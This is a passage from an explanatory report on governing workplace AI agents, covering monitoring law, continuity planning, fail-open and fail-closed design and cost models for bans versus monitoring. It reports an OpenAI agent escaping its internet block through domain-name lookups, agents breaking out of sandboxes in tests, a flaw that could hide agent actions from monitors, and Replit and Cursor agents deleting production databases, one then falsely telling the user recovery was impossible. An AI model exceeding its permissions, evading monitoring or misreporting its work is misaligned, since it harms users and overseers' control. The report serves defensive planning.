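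Employees may also behave differently if they think a manager is reading their questions. Someone who doesn't understand a contract might stop asking the approved chatbot about it and instead ask one on her personal phone, where her employer's protections don't apply. Managers may also be tempted to use security records for other purposes. They could use a log that shows when an agent exceeded its permissions to rank staff by how much they use AI, though nobody agreed to that when the company installed the monitor.

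### What the law requires

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these records. An employer must define a specific purpose for the data and can't later use it for an incompatible one. It also needs a legal basis. Canale and Soulis, discussing how the law applies to their own detector, explain that this is typically the employer's legitimate interest in securing its systems. Consent rarely works, because an employee can't freely refuse her employer. Public authorities can't rely on legitimate interest for their official tasks, so they need another basis.

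An employer may only collect the data it needs for the purpose of the monitoring. If it wants to know which agents run on its laptops, it needs the names of the tools but not the text of employees' prompts. The GDPR doesn't set a fixed retention period for these records, but the employer can't keep them in identifiable form for longer than the purpose requires. It must also tell employees about the monitoring when it collects the data.

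If monitoring is likely to create a high risk for employees, the employer must carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of whether the monitoring is necessary and proportionate. Canale and Soulis advise organisations to assume they need one for any program that checks every laptop every hour.

National employment law can add duties. In France, an employer must inform staff before a device collects personal information about them. In companies with at least 50 employees, it must also inform and consult the works council, a body of elected staff representatives, before introducing a way to monitor staff activity. The French data protection authority generally considers permanent surveillance excessive and expects the employer to check for a less intrusive method. Germany's Works Constitution Act gives works councils a right of co-determination over technical devices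 that monitor employees' behaviour or performance, so an employer with a works council needs its agreement or a ruling from an arbitration body.

The United States has no federal equivalent of the GDPR, and private employers there have much more freedom to monitor the systems they provide than European ones. Some states require notice. New York's Civil Rights Law requires private employers that monitor email or internet use to notify new employees in writing, obtain their acknowledgement and display the notice where staff can see it. The law doesn't require employers to show that the monitoring is necessary, consult staff representatives or delete the records after a set time. It also exempts some processes that only maintain or protect computer systems and don't target a particular person. A company could therefore run the same monitor in its Paris and New York offices, but it would have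 far more to do before switching it on in Paris.

### Informing instead of blocking

Canale and Soulis designed Agent Detector to inform employees without reading their conversations or blocking anything. When it finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the AI tools on the laptop and marks each as approved or not. The window also shows the company's message, a link to its AI policy and a contact address. The employee must tick a box to close the window. The program records which version of the message she acknowledged, and the window reappears after every scan as long as the agent remains.

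Agent Detector collects much less than a monitor that reads requests. It never reads prompts or the contents of files, and it records that an access key exists but not the key itself. Microsoft's equivalent scans don't notify the employee, so she doesn't learn that she is breaking a rule or which approved tool she could use instead.

Informing someone doesn't stop the agent. Suppose an employee starts an unapproved agent at 9:05 and gives it a customer's file, and the next scan runs at 10:00. By then an outside company has had the file's text for almost an hour, and the agent can continue after she ticks the box. Blocking the AI service would have prevented this.

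Canale and Soulis reply that most people who use unapproved agents do so in good faith, that blocking pushes some of them towards personal devices, and that companies already have other tools for blocking. This is reasonable, but they haven't tried the notice on employees, so they have no evidence of how many would stop after seeing it. A company could find out by showing the notice in one department, running the detector silently in a similar one, and comparing the number of unapproved agents after a month. It would have to tell both departments about the monitoring in advance where the law requires it.

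An employee who keeps an unapproved agent may also soon stop reading the notice, because with eight scans in a working day she would have to tick the box eight times. Canale and Soulis recognise this problem and suggest that companies may want to show the notice less often. The acknowledgement is weak evidence anyway, because any program running under the employee's account, including an agent, could write the same record.

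Explaining the rule to employees is probably enough when the harm is small or reversible, as when a developer tries an unapproved assistant on public code. When an agent could send out medical records or make payments, the company needs a control that takes effect before the agent acts, even if it also explains the rule.

### Protecting the monitor's records

A monitor's records can be more valuable to an attacker than any single conversation, because they contain text from many employees and show which actions the monitor allows. An attacker who can change the records can also hide an intrusion. A monitor that runs with high privileges is also a target. Agent Detector runs under Windows' most powerful system account, so someone who replaced the program could control every laptop that runs it.

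Agent Detector stores fewer secrets by masking access keys in known formats and passwords in web addresses before it writes a record. Its installer sets permissions so that only the system and administrators can change the program or its reports. Canale and Soulis recommend treating more than a day without a scan summary from a laptop as a warning that someone may have disabled the detector.

Giving only administrators access helps only if an attacker can't easily gain an administrator's privileges. The ICO found that Capita had not separated its administrative accounts into tiers, which allowed the attacker to gain higher privileges and move between parts of the network. A company can keep the monitor's records under separate accounts that administrators don't use for everyday work, and prevent the people who read the records from changing or deleting them.

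Deleting records sooner also limits what a thief can take. At 500,000 actions a day, a company that keeps records for 30 days holds 15 million, rather than about 183 million if it keeps them for a year. But companies discover some incidents late. OpenAI, for example, took up to eight weeks to document its agent's breach of the Medicare portal. With a 30-day limit, a company that discovered a breach after a similar delay would already have deleted the evidence. As a compromise, a company could delete the full text of conversations after a month and keep a shorter record of each action and verdict for longer, provided it can justify both periods.

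## Keeping the business running when a block, a monitor or a supplier fails

A company that relies on AI has to plan for hours or weeks without it, because how well the company copes depends mostly on what it arranged beforehand. The AI may become unavailable because of a ban, a broken monitor, an agent that has damaged data or a supplier that withdraws a model.

### How long a process can stop and how much data it can lose

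The recovery time objective is the longest time a process may be down. Virginia's state IT agency (VITA) applies the term to both computer systems and business processes in *Recovery Time Objective (RTO)*. The difference matters for AI because staff can get a process running again by doing the work another way while the AI is still down.

The recovery point objective (RPO) limits how much recent data a company may lose. *RPO*, from the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the point in time to which data must be recovered after an outage. With an objective of 15 minutes, a company must be able to restore its data to a point no more than 15 minutes before the failure.

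Suppose an online shop uses an agent to read refund requests, check the orders and update customers' records. The shop receives 150 requests an hour. The agent could handle 250, while the five people in customer service could handle 50 by hand. The shop promises a same-day reply, so it sets a recovery time objective of four hours.

If the agent fails at 9:00, the backlog grows by 100 requests an hour and reaches 400 by 13:00. When the agent returns, it can clear only 100 more requests an hour than arrive, so the backlog lasts until 17:00. The shop has met its objective for the agent, but customers have had slow replies for eight hours. To get normal service back within four hours, the shop has to restore the agent within two hours.

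The recovery point objective determines how often the shop makes backups. At 150 changes an hour, the shop risks losing about 38 changes if it backs up every 15 minutes, or a whole working day's 1,200 if it backs up nightly.

These figures assume that someone notices the damage at once. If the agent has been recording wrong refund amounts for three days, every backup from those days contains the errors. Going back to the last clean copy would erase about 3,600 changes, most of them correct. A log of each change with the previous value would be better, because staff could reverse only the wrong ones. Reviewing the agent's work each evening would also limit the errors to correct to at most a day's worth.

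### When a block removes AI that a process needs

Italy's block on ChatGPT in April 2023 lasted about a month. Programmers there lost at most a few per cent of their output, but they could still write code themselves. A department that has handed a whole task to an agent may no longer have enough people to do it. If the shop lost its agent for a similar period, 20 working days, and did nothing else, the backlog would reach 16,000 requests.

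A company that imposes its own ban can at least choose the date and first look for processes that depend on the banned tools. Asking staff is unlikely to be enough, because nobody may remember a script that a former colleague set up. Network logs are more reliable. A server that contacts an AI service at 2:00 every night is probably running an automated job.

The company can then run the block in a mode that only records what it would have stopped. A week-long trial is too short, since some jobs run only at the end of the month or quarter. Confidential data can keep leaving the company during the trial, so if the company has already discovered a leak, it should probably block the service immediately and make exceptions for essential processes as they fail.

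### When a monitor breaks

On 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update to Falcon, its software for detecting intruders on Windows computers, and crashed machines that Falcon was meant to protect. This is the best-known case of security software stopping the machines it protects, though it did not involve a language model. According to CrowdStrike's analysis, the update supplied 21 data fields where Falcon expected 20. Falcon then tried to read memory it had no access to. Because Falcon runs in the operating system's kernel, Windows crashed too.

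CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed. Many could not start up properly to receive the corrected version, so someone had to start each one in a recovery mode and delete the faulty file by hand. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

Such a short mistake took so long to fix because machines had to be repaired by hand. At 15 minutes per repair, a company with 10,000 crashed laptops would need 2,500 hours of work, which would take 20 technicians about 16 working days.

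An AI monitor that runs on a supplier's servers is unlikely to crash laptops, but if it fails, it can stop every agent that needs its approval to act. A bad rule could have the same effect. For example, an update that made the monitor treat the company's own mail server as an outside destination might block every email agents tried to send.

At OpenAI, an AI control failed in the opposite way and let an agent continue. On 20 September 2026, an agent that was supposed to have no internet access during a training run discovered that it could send questions to a public chatbot through the system that looks up domain names. OpenAI's monitor raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and reviewers received it within another three. The run should then have stopped automatically. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that it did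 not, which left staff confused about whether to stop it. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

An agent that takes one action every ten seconds would take 900 in two and a half hours. A company should therefore test the stop mechanism as well as the monitor, and decide in advance who may stop the agent. OpenAI says it expects staff to pause an activity in its own training and testing if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. This rule is useful because it limits how long an agent keeps working while staff discuss an unclear alarm.

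A monitor may also stop checking some actions without anyone noticing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research found a flaw in OpenAI's internal system that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though the two groups had not verified this. A company can look for such gaps by sending a harmless imitation of a forbidden action through the monitor every ten minutes. If the monitor allows it, the company should treat the monitor as broken. This test would reveal a complete failure quickly, but could miss a gap that affects only some kinds of action.

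### When an agent destroys data

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a coding-tool company. By his account, he had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. It then told him it could not restore the data.

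That was false. Lemkin tried Replit's rollback feature and recovered the database. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the records by hand, and the interruption would have lasted much longer. Paul Cragg of NormCyber advises in ITPro against relying on an agent's own account of what it did. He recommends recording every action at the system level, in a store the agent can't alter. The same caution applies to an agent's advice about recovery.

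Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would automatically separate development databases from production ones. An agent that can reach only a test copy can't delete the original, but the backups have to be kept separate too. If one password gives access to both the database and its backups, an agent that misuses it can destroy both.

The shop's recovery point objective would be useless in that case. The shop might nominally have a backup from 15 minutes ago, while the newest copy that the agent could not reach was a week old. It would then lose five working days of changes, or 6,000 at 1,200 a day. The objective should therefore refer to the newest copy that the agent cannot reach.

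### When a supplier withdraws a model

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards available only to selected partners. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned of a report in which Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says weaker models could find the same ones.

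Customers had almost no warning before they lost access to Fable 5. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on a Friday. Willison ran a script that sent the model a short message about once a minute, and his access ended at 9:59 pm. The error message said to use Claude Opus 4.8, since Anthropic's other models remained available.

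A process that could switch models automatically might have been interrupted for seconds, while one that needed someone to change a setting could have stopped until Monday. Probably few companies depended heavily on a model that was three days old, but the same order a year later could have affected far more of their work.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July after an absence of 19 days, according to *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos* (McCann, 2026). Anthropic restored it first on its own services and was still working to bring it back to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Mythos 5 had been available again to some US organisations since the government gave its approval on 26 June.

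The restored Fable 5 had a new safety classifier, an AI monitor that checks requests to the model. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gives no figure for the increase. Fable 5's classifiers already blocked many requests that were probably harmless, because Anthropic wanted a wide safety margin. When a request is flagged, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 handles the request instead.

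This keeps work going, but with a weaker model. A company that chose Fable 5 because Opus 4.8 could not do a particular task would still be unable to do it, and the failure might be harder to notice than an error message. When a model returns, the company should repeat its tests, even if the name is the same, and check the price. On several subscription plans, customers could use Fable 5 within their normal allowance only until 7 July and then had to pay with usage credits.

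Users of Cursor, a coding tool, had much more warning of a possible withdrawal. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) announced on 28 August that OpenAI intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor on 12 November, 76 days later. OpenAI said it could not be confident that SpaceX would respect its terms of service, because other companies owned by Elon Musk had broken its contracts. The contract allowed OpenAI to cancel within a limited time after a change of owner, and 12 November was the latest date available.

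The withdrawal never took effect. On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had by then renamed the tool Grok Build. The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that users will also get newer models, including Astra, which OpenAI had planned to withhold. The agreement includes stronger protections governing how SpaceX may use the models and their output.

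Teams using Cursor could still have lost time by starting to move to another tool in September, since the move turned out to be unnecessary, but waiting would have risked losing access in November. Testing an alternative and postponing the full move was probably the reasonable response that took the least work. Developers could also have kept using OpenAI's models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, according to IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026).

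Customers have little legal protection when a supplier stops serving them. The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026) notes that Europe's cloud-switching rules cover only customers who choose to leave a provider. A company therefore has to negotiate a notice period in its contract. It should also ask what happens if either business changes owner, and whether its software supplier has a similar guarantee from the model's developer. A notice period would not have helped with the export controls on Fable 5, because Anthropic had to comply immediately.

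OpenAI kept ChatGPT and its public programming interface running during its September pause, which applied only to internal work. After the agent reached the chatbot, the company stopped training its most capable models, evaluating them and running them with tools. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that internal work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the incident. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their sandboxes. Some reached the live internet through previously unknown software flaws and badly configured services, which OpenAI then corrected.

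A pause like this can still delay a model that a customer is waiting for, so a company should not schedule the replacement of an old system for the week a new model is due.

### Choosing whether actions stop or continue

When a control stops working, the agent's actions can either continue unchecked (fail-open) or stop until the control works again (fail-closed). Claude Code's auto mode fails closed when its classifier returns no verdict, and asks the user to decide after repeated blocks. A company that connects its own monitor has to choose between failing open and failing closed for each kind of task.

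| Task | If the monitor fails | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting text | Fail-open | An employee reads the draft before using it |
| Changing customer records | Fail-closed, with urgent changes made by hand | Wrong changes affect customers and may spread to other systems |
| Changing production systems | Fail-closed, with an emergency route for named engineers | One wrong command can stop the service for everyone |

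Fail-open, where an agent keeps running when its monitor fails, suits drafting only if the agent can't send the text or upload files by itself. If it can, the company should block those actions while the monitor is down and let the drafting continue. A customer service agent could keep looking up orders and preparing refunds, and an employee could check and enter the urgent refunds. This keeps more of the process running than stopping the whole agent would.

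Production systems need an emergency route that lets an engineer make repairs without the monitor's approval, because the monitor may fail while something else, such as the website, is also down. Only people should be able to use this route, not the agent, and it should record what they do.

At the invented company described earlier, the monitor stops about eight harmful actions in a working day. If it fails for one of the day's eight hours and the agents fail open, about one more harmful action gets through. If they fail closed, about 62,500 actions wait for an hour. Which is worse depends on whether the harmful action would spoil a draft or delete a database.

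An attacker can exploit either setting. If agents fail open, an attacker who disables the monitor can act unmonitored. If they fail closed, an attacker can stop the company's work by disabling the monitor. Failing closed is still the better choice for a dangerous action, because a company can usually recover from a delay more easily than from a theft.

### When the agent and its monitor use the same supplier

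A company that buys its agent and its monitor from one supplier can lose both in one outage. An agent that isn't running can't do any harm, so the difficulty comes during recovery. The company might switch the agent to another supplier's model within minutes, but the monitor would still be down. The company would then have to run the replacement unchecked or leave it switched off.

Whether the monitor stays available also depends on what has failed. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5, its other models kept working, so a monitor running on Claude Sonnet would have too. If the supplier closes a customer's account or has a full outage, the customer loses both the agent and the monitor.

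Moving only the monitor to a second supplier makes interruptions more frequent. Suppose each supplier is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or 3.6 hours in a 30-day month, and the agent fails closed. If the agent and monitor go down together, the agent is unavailable for those 3.6 hours. If they use different suppliers whose outages are independent, an outage at either one stops the agent:

1 − (0.995 × 0.995) = 0.010, or about 7.2 hours a month

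A monitor from another developer may still catch more mistakes, but it doesn't improve availability. To do that, the company needs a working agent and a working monitor at each supplier, so that it can move both at once. The process would then stop only when both suppliers were down:

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025, or about 65 seconds a month

This figure is far too optimistic for a real company. Switching takes time, and two AI suppliers may rent computers from the same cloud provider. If one large supplier fails, its customers may also move to the other and overload it. A company should ask both suppliers where their models run before it pays for the second.

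### What the remedies cost

A second supplier is expensive mainly because of the work needed to keep it usable. The company has to negotiate another contract and repeat its privacy review. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so someone has to test them regularly. If the shop ran 200 old refund requests through its spare agent each month and spent two minutes checking each answer, the checking would take nearly seven hours a month.

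The company also has to test the monitor with the spare agent. In Zhang's tests, fixed rules worked much better on some models than on others, so error rates measured on the usual agent may not apply to the spare. For a task that can wait a week, all this probably isn't worth the expense.

Staff can take over from an agent only if they still know how to do the work. The shop could have its five employees each handle refunds without the agent for four hours a month, or 20 hours in total. They would need their own permission to change customer records and a copy of the refund rules outside the agent's instructions. A practice session would reveal a missing password when it does little harm.

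Even with practice, five people could not match the agent's capacity, so they also need to know which requests to handle first. If 20% of requests are urgent, 30 urgent requests arrive each hour. The staff can process 50 an hour, so they could keep up with the urgent ones indefinitely. The other requests would be late, but the shop could maintain a minimum service however long the agent was down.

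Staged roll-out limits the damage from a faulty update or rule. If a company sent an update like CrowdStrike's to 1% of its 10,000 laptops first, it would have to repair only 100 of them, which would take 25 hours of work instead of 2,500. CrowdStrike introduced staged releases for this kind of update after the outage. The test group should include people who do different kinds of work, because a new rule may cause no trouble for the IT department and still stop the accounts department from making any payments.

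Releasing a rule in stages leaves the machines that get it last without the new protection for longer. This delay matters little when the company is refining an old rule, but a lot when attackers are already using the technique it is meant to stop. In that case, the company could shorten each stage from a day to an hour, though it would find fewer faults before the rule reached every machine.

Backups and reversible actions are often the cheapest way to protect data. For example, the agent can mark a record as deleted and leave the final deletion to a separate program 30 days later, so that staff can restore the record in the meantime. This requires more storage, and the company may have to delete a customer's personal data sooner if the customer has a legal right to demand it. Staff should also practise restoring a backup, since they can't know how long it takes until they try.

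Some actions are harder to make reversible. Nobody can take back an email after the recipient has read it, and a bank may be unable to recover a payment. The shop could hold each refund for 30 minutes. With 150 refunds an hour, about 75 would be waiting at any time, and staff could cancel them all if they noticed a problem. Customers would probably accept that delay for a refund, but not for a payment they needed immediately.

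### Continuity rules for financial firms

Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has made many of these precautions compulsory for banks, insurers and other financial firms. Firms must set recovery time and recovery point objectives for each function, taking into account whether it is critical and how its failure could affect the market. According to the text reproduced by Cyberday, these time objectives must ensure that firms meet agreed service levels even in extreme scenarios.

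Firms must also decide which data to back up and how often, based on how critical or confidential the data is, according to Springlex's *Article 12 Backup policies and procedures, restoration and recovery procedures and methods* (2022). If they restore backups using their own systems, DORA requires those systems to be physically and logically separate from the originals. A bank that followed this rule would be less likely to lose both its data and its means of recovery to the same agent.

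After an incident, firms have to check that their data is correct, which may include comparing it with other records. If a bank's AI agent had entered wrong refund amounts, for instance, the bank would have to restart the agent and also compare its customer records with the payments it had made.

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets more detailed requirements. *Article 24*, reproduced by Advisera, covers central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets and take on the risk that one side fails to pay. Their continuity policy must set a maximum recovery time of two hours for critical functions. A 19-day suspension like Fable 5's would be 228 times as long. A central counterparty could use such a model in a critical function only if it could resume that function within two hours, using another model or a method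 that doesn't need AI.

Although DORA does not impose the two-hour limit on every financial firm, it requires firms to test their continuity plans at least once a year and to have an exit strategy for technology suppliers that support critical or important functions. A hosted AI model used for such a function would normally fall under these rules. A bank would therefore have to plan how to move its agent elsewhere before the supplier gave notice, while an online shop could legally wait until the model was withdrawn.

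## Comparing the strategies by expected loss

A company can compare restriction with monitoring by estimating what each would cost on an average day, including the harm it fails to prevent. It has to guess most of the inputs, but it can change the guesses one at a time to see which of them affect the result most.

### A monitor compared with a ban

The calculation uses the invented company whose agents take 500,000 actions a day. Every input is invented except the monitor's error rates, which come from Anthropic's test of auto mode. Nobody knows whether those rates would hold at such a company.

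| Input | Invented value |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions per day without any control | 10 |
| Average cost of a harmful action | $5,000 |
| Share of harmful actions the monitor stops | 49.8% (60% coverage, 17% miss rate) |
| False blocks per day | 1,200, at $1 each |
| Cost of running the monitor | $5,000 a day |
| Share of AI use that continues unseen after a ban | 40% |
| Value of all AI use to the company | V dollars a day |

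With no control, the company loses 10 × $5,000 = $50,000 a day. A monitor costs the harm it misses, the false blocks and the running costs:

monitoring = 5.02 × $5,000 + 1,200 × $1 + $5,000 = $31,300

A ban costs the harm from the use that continues, plus the value of the use that stops:

ban = 0.4 × $50,000 + 0.6 × V = $20,000 + 0.6V

The ban is therefore cheaper than the monitor only if V is below about $18,800 a day. If the company has 1,000 employees whose time is worth $60 an hour, and AI saves each of them 0.7 hours a day, roughly what workers reported in Section's survey, V would be $42,000. The ban would cost $45,200, barely less than doing nothing.

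If each harmful action cost $50,000 instead of $5,000, the ban would be cheaper than the monitor for any V below about $95,300, so the company should prefer the ban at a V of $42,000.

The ban's expected loss also depends on how many people obey it. If more than about 63% of AI use continued, the ban would cost more than the monitor even if AI were worth nothing to the company. Section's survey found about two-thirds as many regular users under a ban as without a policy. If the ban caused the whole difference, continued use would be just above that limit. Stricter enforcement has a limited benefit because it also stops more useful work. If only 20% of use continued, the threshold for V would rise from $18,800 to about $26,600.

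The monitor's weakness is the cost of false blocks. Its expected loss is lower than that of having no control as long as a false block costs less than about $16.60, which is enough to pay for a five-minute review by an analyst. But the 99,000 false blocks a day implied by Ji and colleagues' harder test would cost more than all the harm, even at $1 each.

### Restricting the most dangerous access and monitoring the rest

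A company doesn't have to treat all AI use alike. Suppose 80% of the harm comes from a few powers, such as making payments and deleting production data. The company withholds those powers from its agents, gives up 5% of V, and monitors everything else. Two harmful actions a day remain, and the monitor stops about one of them:

mixed policy = 1.004 × $5,000 + $1,200 + $5,000 + 0.05V = about $11,200 + 0.05V

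This strategy costs less than monitoring alone when V is below about $401,600 a day. It costs less than the ban at any V, because the company loses less to harm and gives up less useful work.

| Strategy, with V at $42,000 a day | Daily cost at $5,000 per harmful action | Daily cost at $50,000 per harmful action |
|---|---|---|
| No control | $50,000 | $500,000 |
| Ban | $45,200 | $225,200 |
| Monitoring alone | $31,300 | $257,200 |
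| Narrow restriction alone | $12,100 | $102,100 |
| Narrow restriction plus monitoring | $13,300 | $58,500 |

Most of the saving comes from the restriction. At $5,000 per harmful action, the company would do slightly better without the monitor, which now prevents about $5,000 of harm a day at a cost of $6,200. The monitor pays for itself if a harmful action costs more than about $6,200, or if the company reduces the monitor's cost by sending it fewer actions.

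These results depend on a restriction that removes 80% of the harm and gives up only 5% of the value. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) gives a reason to expect such a favourable trade-off. It models an agent with five levels of authority, from 0 to 4, and assumes, without measuring it, that the risk of an incident rises with the square of the level. Reducing the agent's authority from 4 to 2 would then cut the risk by 75%, though the agent would almost always fail at tasks that need level 3 or 4. The trade-off is poor when the dangerous power is the reason for having the agent. If an accounts department uses its agent mainly to pay invoices, withholding the power to make payments might give up 90% of V, and the restriction would be worthwhile only if V were below about $22,300.

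The drawbacks of restriction may also be smaller than they used to be. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept that fixed rules against prompt injection make agents complete fewer tasks and use more tokens than defences that rely on a model's judgement. But they argue that people have to approve fewer actions when the rules already guarantee that an action is safe, and that earlier tests ignored this benefit. On two sets of test tasks, their agent, which plans its work around the rules, needed approval for fewer consequential actions and was no less useful.

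### Published models of security spending

Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb's 2002 model, the best-known model of security spending, also weighs costs against expected losses. The University of Maryland (2025), where both worked, presents it as a way to decide how much to invest when no strategy is clearly best for the defender. For the two families of risk curves Gordon and Loeb analysed, the best budget never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss.

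The hypothetical monitor passes this test when used alone, since its $5,000 running cost is 10% of the $50,000 at risk. With the narrow restriction in place, only $10,000 a day is at risk, and the monitor's cost is 50% of that. This agrees with the table, where adding the monitor raised the total cost.

Gordon and Loeb treat the risk as given, whereas a company that decides how much AI to use also changes its risk. Choi (2026), in *The Security Cost of Intelligence*, adds this decision to the model:

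expected loss = [α ÷ (α + d)] × λ × α × θ

Here α is how widely the company deploys AI, d is its security spending, λ is how severe a breach would be and θ is how capable the AI is. The part in square brackets is the probability of a breach, and the rest is the damage. If the company halves its deployment but not its security spending, the expected loss falls by more than half, because a breach becomes both less likely and less damaging. The invented company's calculation assumes that harm falls only in proportion to use, so it may understate the benefit of using AI more narrowly. This extra benefit does little to strengthen the case for a ban, since the company's security spending doesn't protect AI use on personal accounts.

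Choi also finds that a company may do best to deploy less AI as the AI improves, if a breach would be severe and more capable systems need wider access. To illustrate, Choi uses IBM's breach costs to set λ for four industries. All four would deploy 4.00 units of AI if there were no security risk, but with the risk, retailers would deploy 2.62 and healthcare firms 1.00. If λ is high enough relative to an organisation's readiness to use AI, it does best to deploy none.

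The link between capability and access is an assumption of the model. If a company can use a better AI model without widening its access, the effect disappears. This favours the mixed policy over a general ban, but Choi presents the industry figures as illustrations, not as estimates of what companies do.

### What the averages leave out

Harmful actions that cost $5,000 on average could still include a ruinous loss. The average would be about $5,000 if 9,999 out of every 10,000 harmful actions cost $4,000 and the other cost $10 million. At ten harmful actions a day, or 2,500 in a working year, the company would have about a 22% chance of at least one $10 million loss. The monitor would reduce this to about 12%, while withholding the access that makes such a loss possible could reduce it almost to zero. A company that a $10 million loss would bankrupt should restrict that access even if the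 restriction costs more than it saves on average. Rare ruinous losses therefore favour restriction, provided the company chooses what to restrict by the worst possible loss and not by the number of incidents.

Insurers often add a charge for extreme losses to cover this. Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, propose such a premium for agents, based partly on the average loss in the worst 5% of cases. They applied their method to 1,000 records of coding-agent sessions and simulated intervening only when the expected saving exceeded the cost. This reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%. Their method reviewed 18.8% of the sessions, while a panel of AI reviewers had to review 51.3% for the same reduction.

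Insurers don't yet have a claims history for agents, so Xu and colleagues had to estimate losses from public incidents. Their result therefore supports selective review more strongly than it supports any dollar figure. They also warn that running many agents doesn't average out the risk if a faulty model update can make them all fail together. Attacks can also come in clusters, and *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) extends Gordon and Loeb's model to this case. An average of ten harmful actions a day could mean several quiet weeks followed by a day with hundreds, when reviewers are least able to keep up.

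Hidden use may be more harmful than approved use, for example because staff use free chatbots with weaker privacy terms. If each hidden action were 57% more harmful on average, the ban would cost more than the monitor at any V. Hidden use may also be less harmful, because a chatbot on an employee's phone can leak a customer's file but can't delete the company's database. If each hidden action were half as harmful on average, the ban would cost less than the monitor for any V up to about $35,500. Hidden use therefore weakens the case for a ban when the main worry is leaked data, and may strengthen it when the main worry is what agents do with the company's own systems.

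Attackers who learn how a monitor works can make it miss more attacks. If the miss rate rose from 17% to 50%, monitoring would cost $41,200 a day. A withheld permission doesn't weaken in this way, though attackers may turn to the permissions the agent still has. If the restriction in the mixed policy prevented only 50% of the harm instead of 80%, the policy would cost about $18,800 plus 5% of V, still much less than monitoring alone. The case for restriction is therefore stronger when attackers adapt, but this matters little if most of the harm is accidental.

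The most serious difficulty is that a company can't measure its base rate of harmful actions well. If it reviewed 50,000 random actions and found one harmful one, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.25 to 56 harmful actions a day. That range includes the point, about 2.5 harmful actions a day, below which the monitor costs more than it saves. At 56 a day and a V of $42,000, even the ban would be cheaper than monitoring alone.

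This uncertainty favours measures with a small worst-case loss, though it doesn't favour either strategy in general. Giving up 5% of V costs this company $2,100 a day whatever the base rate is. At the low end of the interval, the company would waste about half of that, while at the high end it would prevent about $224,000 of harm a day.

### When restriction or monitoring is most convincing

The case for restriction is strongest when nobody can undo a mistake. SC Media's *6 ways teams can leverage zero-trust to manage AI agents* reports that in April 2026 a coding agent in Cursor deleted the production database and backups of a company called PocketOS after encountering a mismatch in its credentials. A monitor that checked the command before it ran might still have let it through, but the agent could not have deleted the database through an account that lacked permission to do so.

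Restriction is also better when the monitor checks few actions. If the invented company's monitor checked only 20% of actions and cost the same to run, monitoring would cost $47,100 a day, almost as much as having no control. The company's database can still reject deletions from every account except those of two named engineers. This protects the data from both approved and unknown agents, unless an agent obtains one of the engineers' passwords.

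The case for monitoring is strongest when so much of the work uses AI that removing it would be very expensive, and when people can reverse its mistakes if they learn of them in time. Suppose an agent updates customer records all day. A wrong address might cost $20 to correct on the same day, but far more after a month of misdirected deliveries. Taking away the agent's permission to change addresses would block correct changes along with wrong ones, whereas a monitor can tell them apart by comparing each change with the customer's message.

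However, when mistakes are very cheap to reverse, the monitor may not be worth its cost either. At $200 per harmful action, the invented company would lose $2,000 a day with no controls and $7,200 a day with the monitor. It would do better to keep backups and check a sample of the work.

### A policy graded by reversibility and reach

A company can apply this reasoning to each kind of action by considering whether someone can undo it and how many people, records or systems one mistake can affect. Security teams often call this second factor the blast radius. ITPro lists agents that need particular attention, including coding assistants that can change shared code, tools that can alter user accounts, and agents connected to email or finance systems.

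| | Affects one person, file or record | Affects many people or systems |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Let the agent act and review a sample. Example: editing a draft | Let a monitor check first, then apply the change in stages. Example: changing prices across an online shop |
| Hard to undo | Let a monitor check first, and ask a person in doubtful or expensive cases. Example: emailing a customer | Withhold the permission and have a named person do it. Example: deleting a production database |

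The categories depend on the company's systems. A company can make actions easier to undo, for example by holding refunds or delaying final deletions, and this can let it give its agents more freedom.

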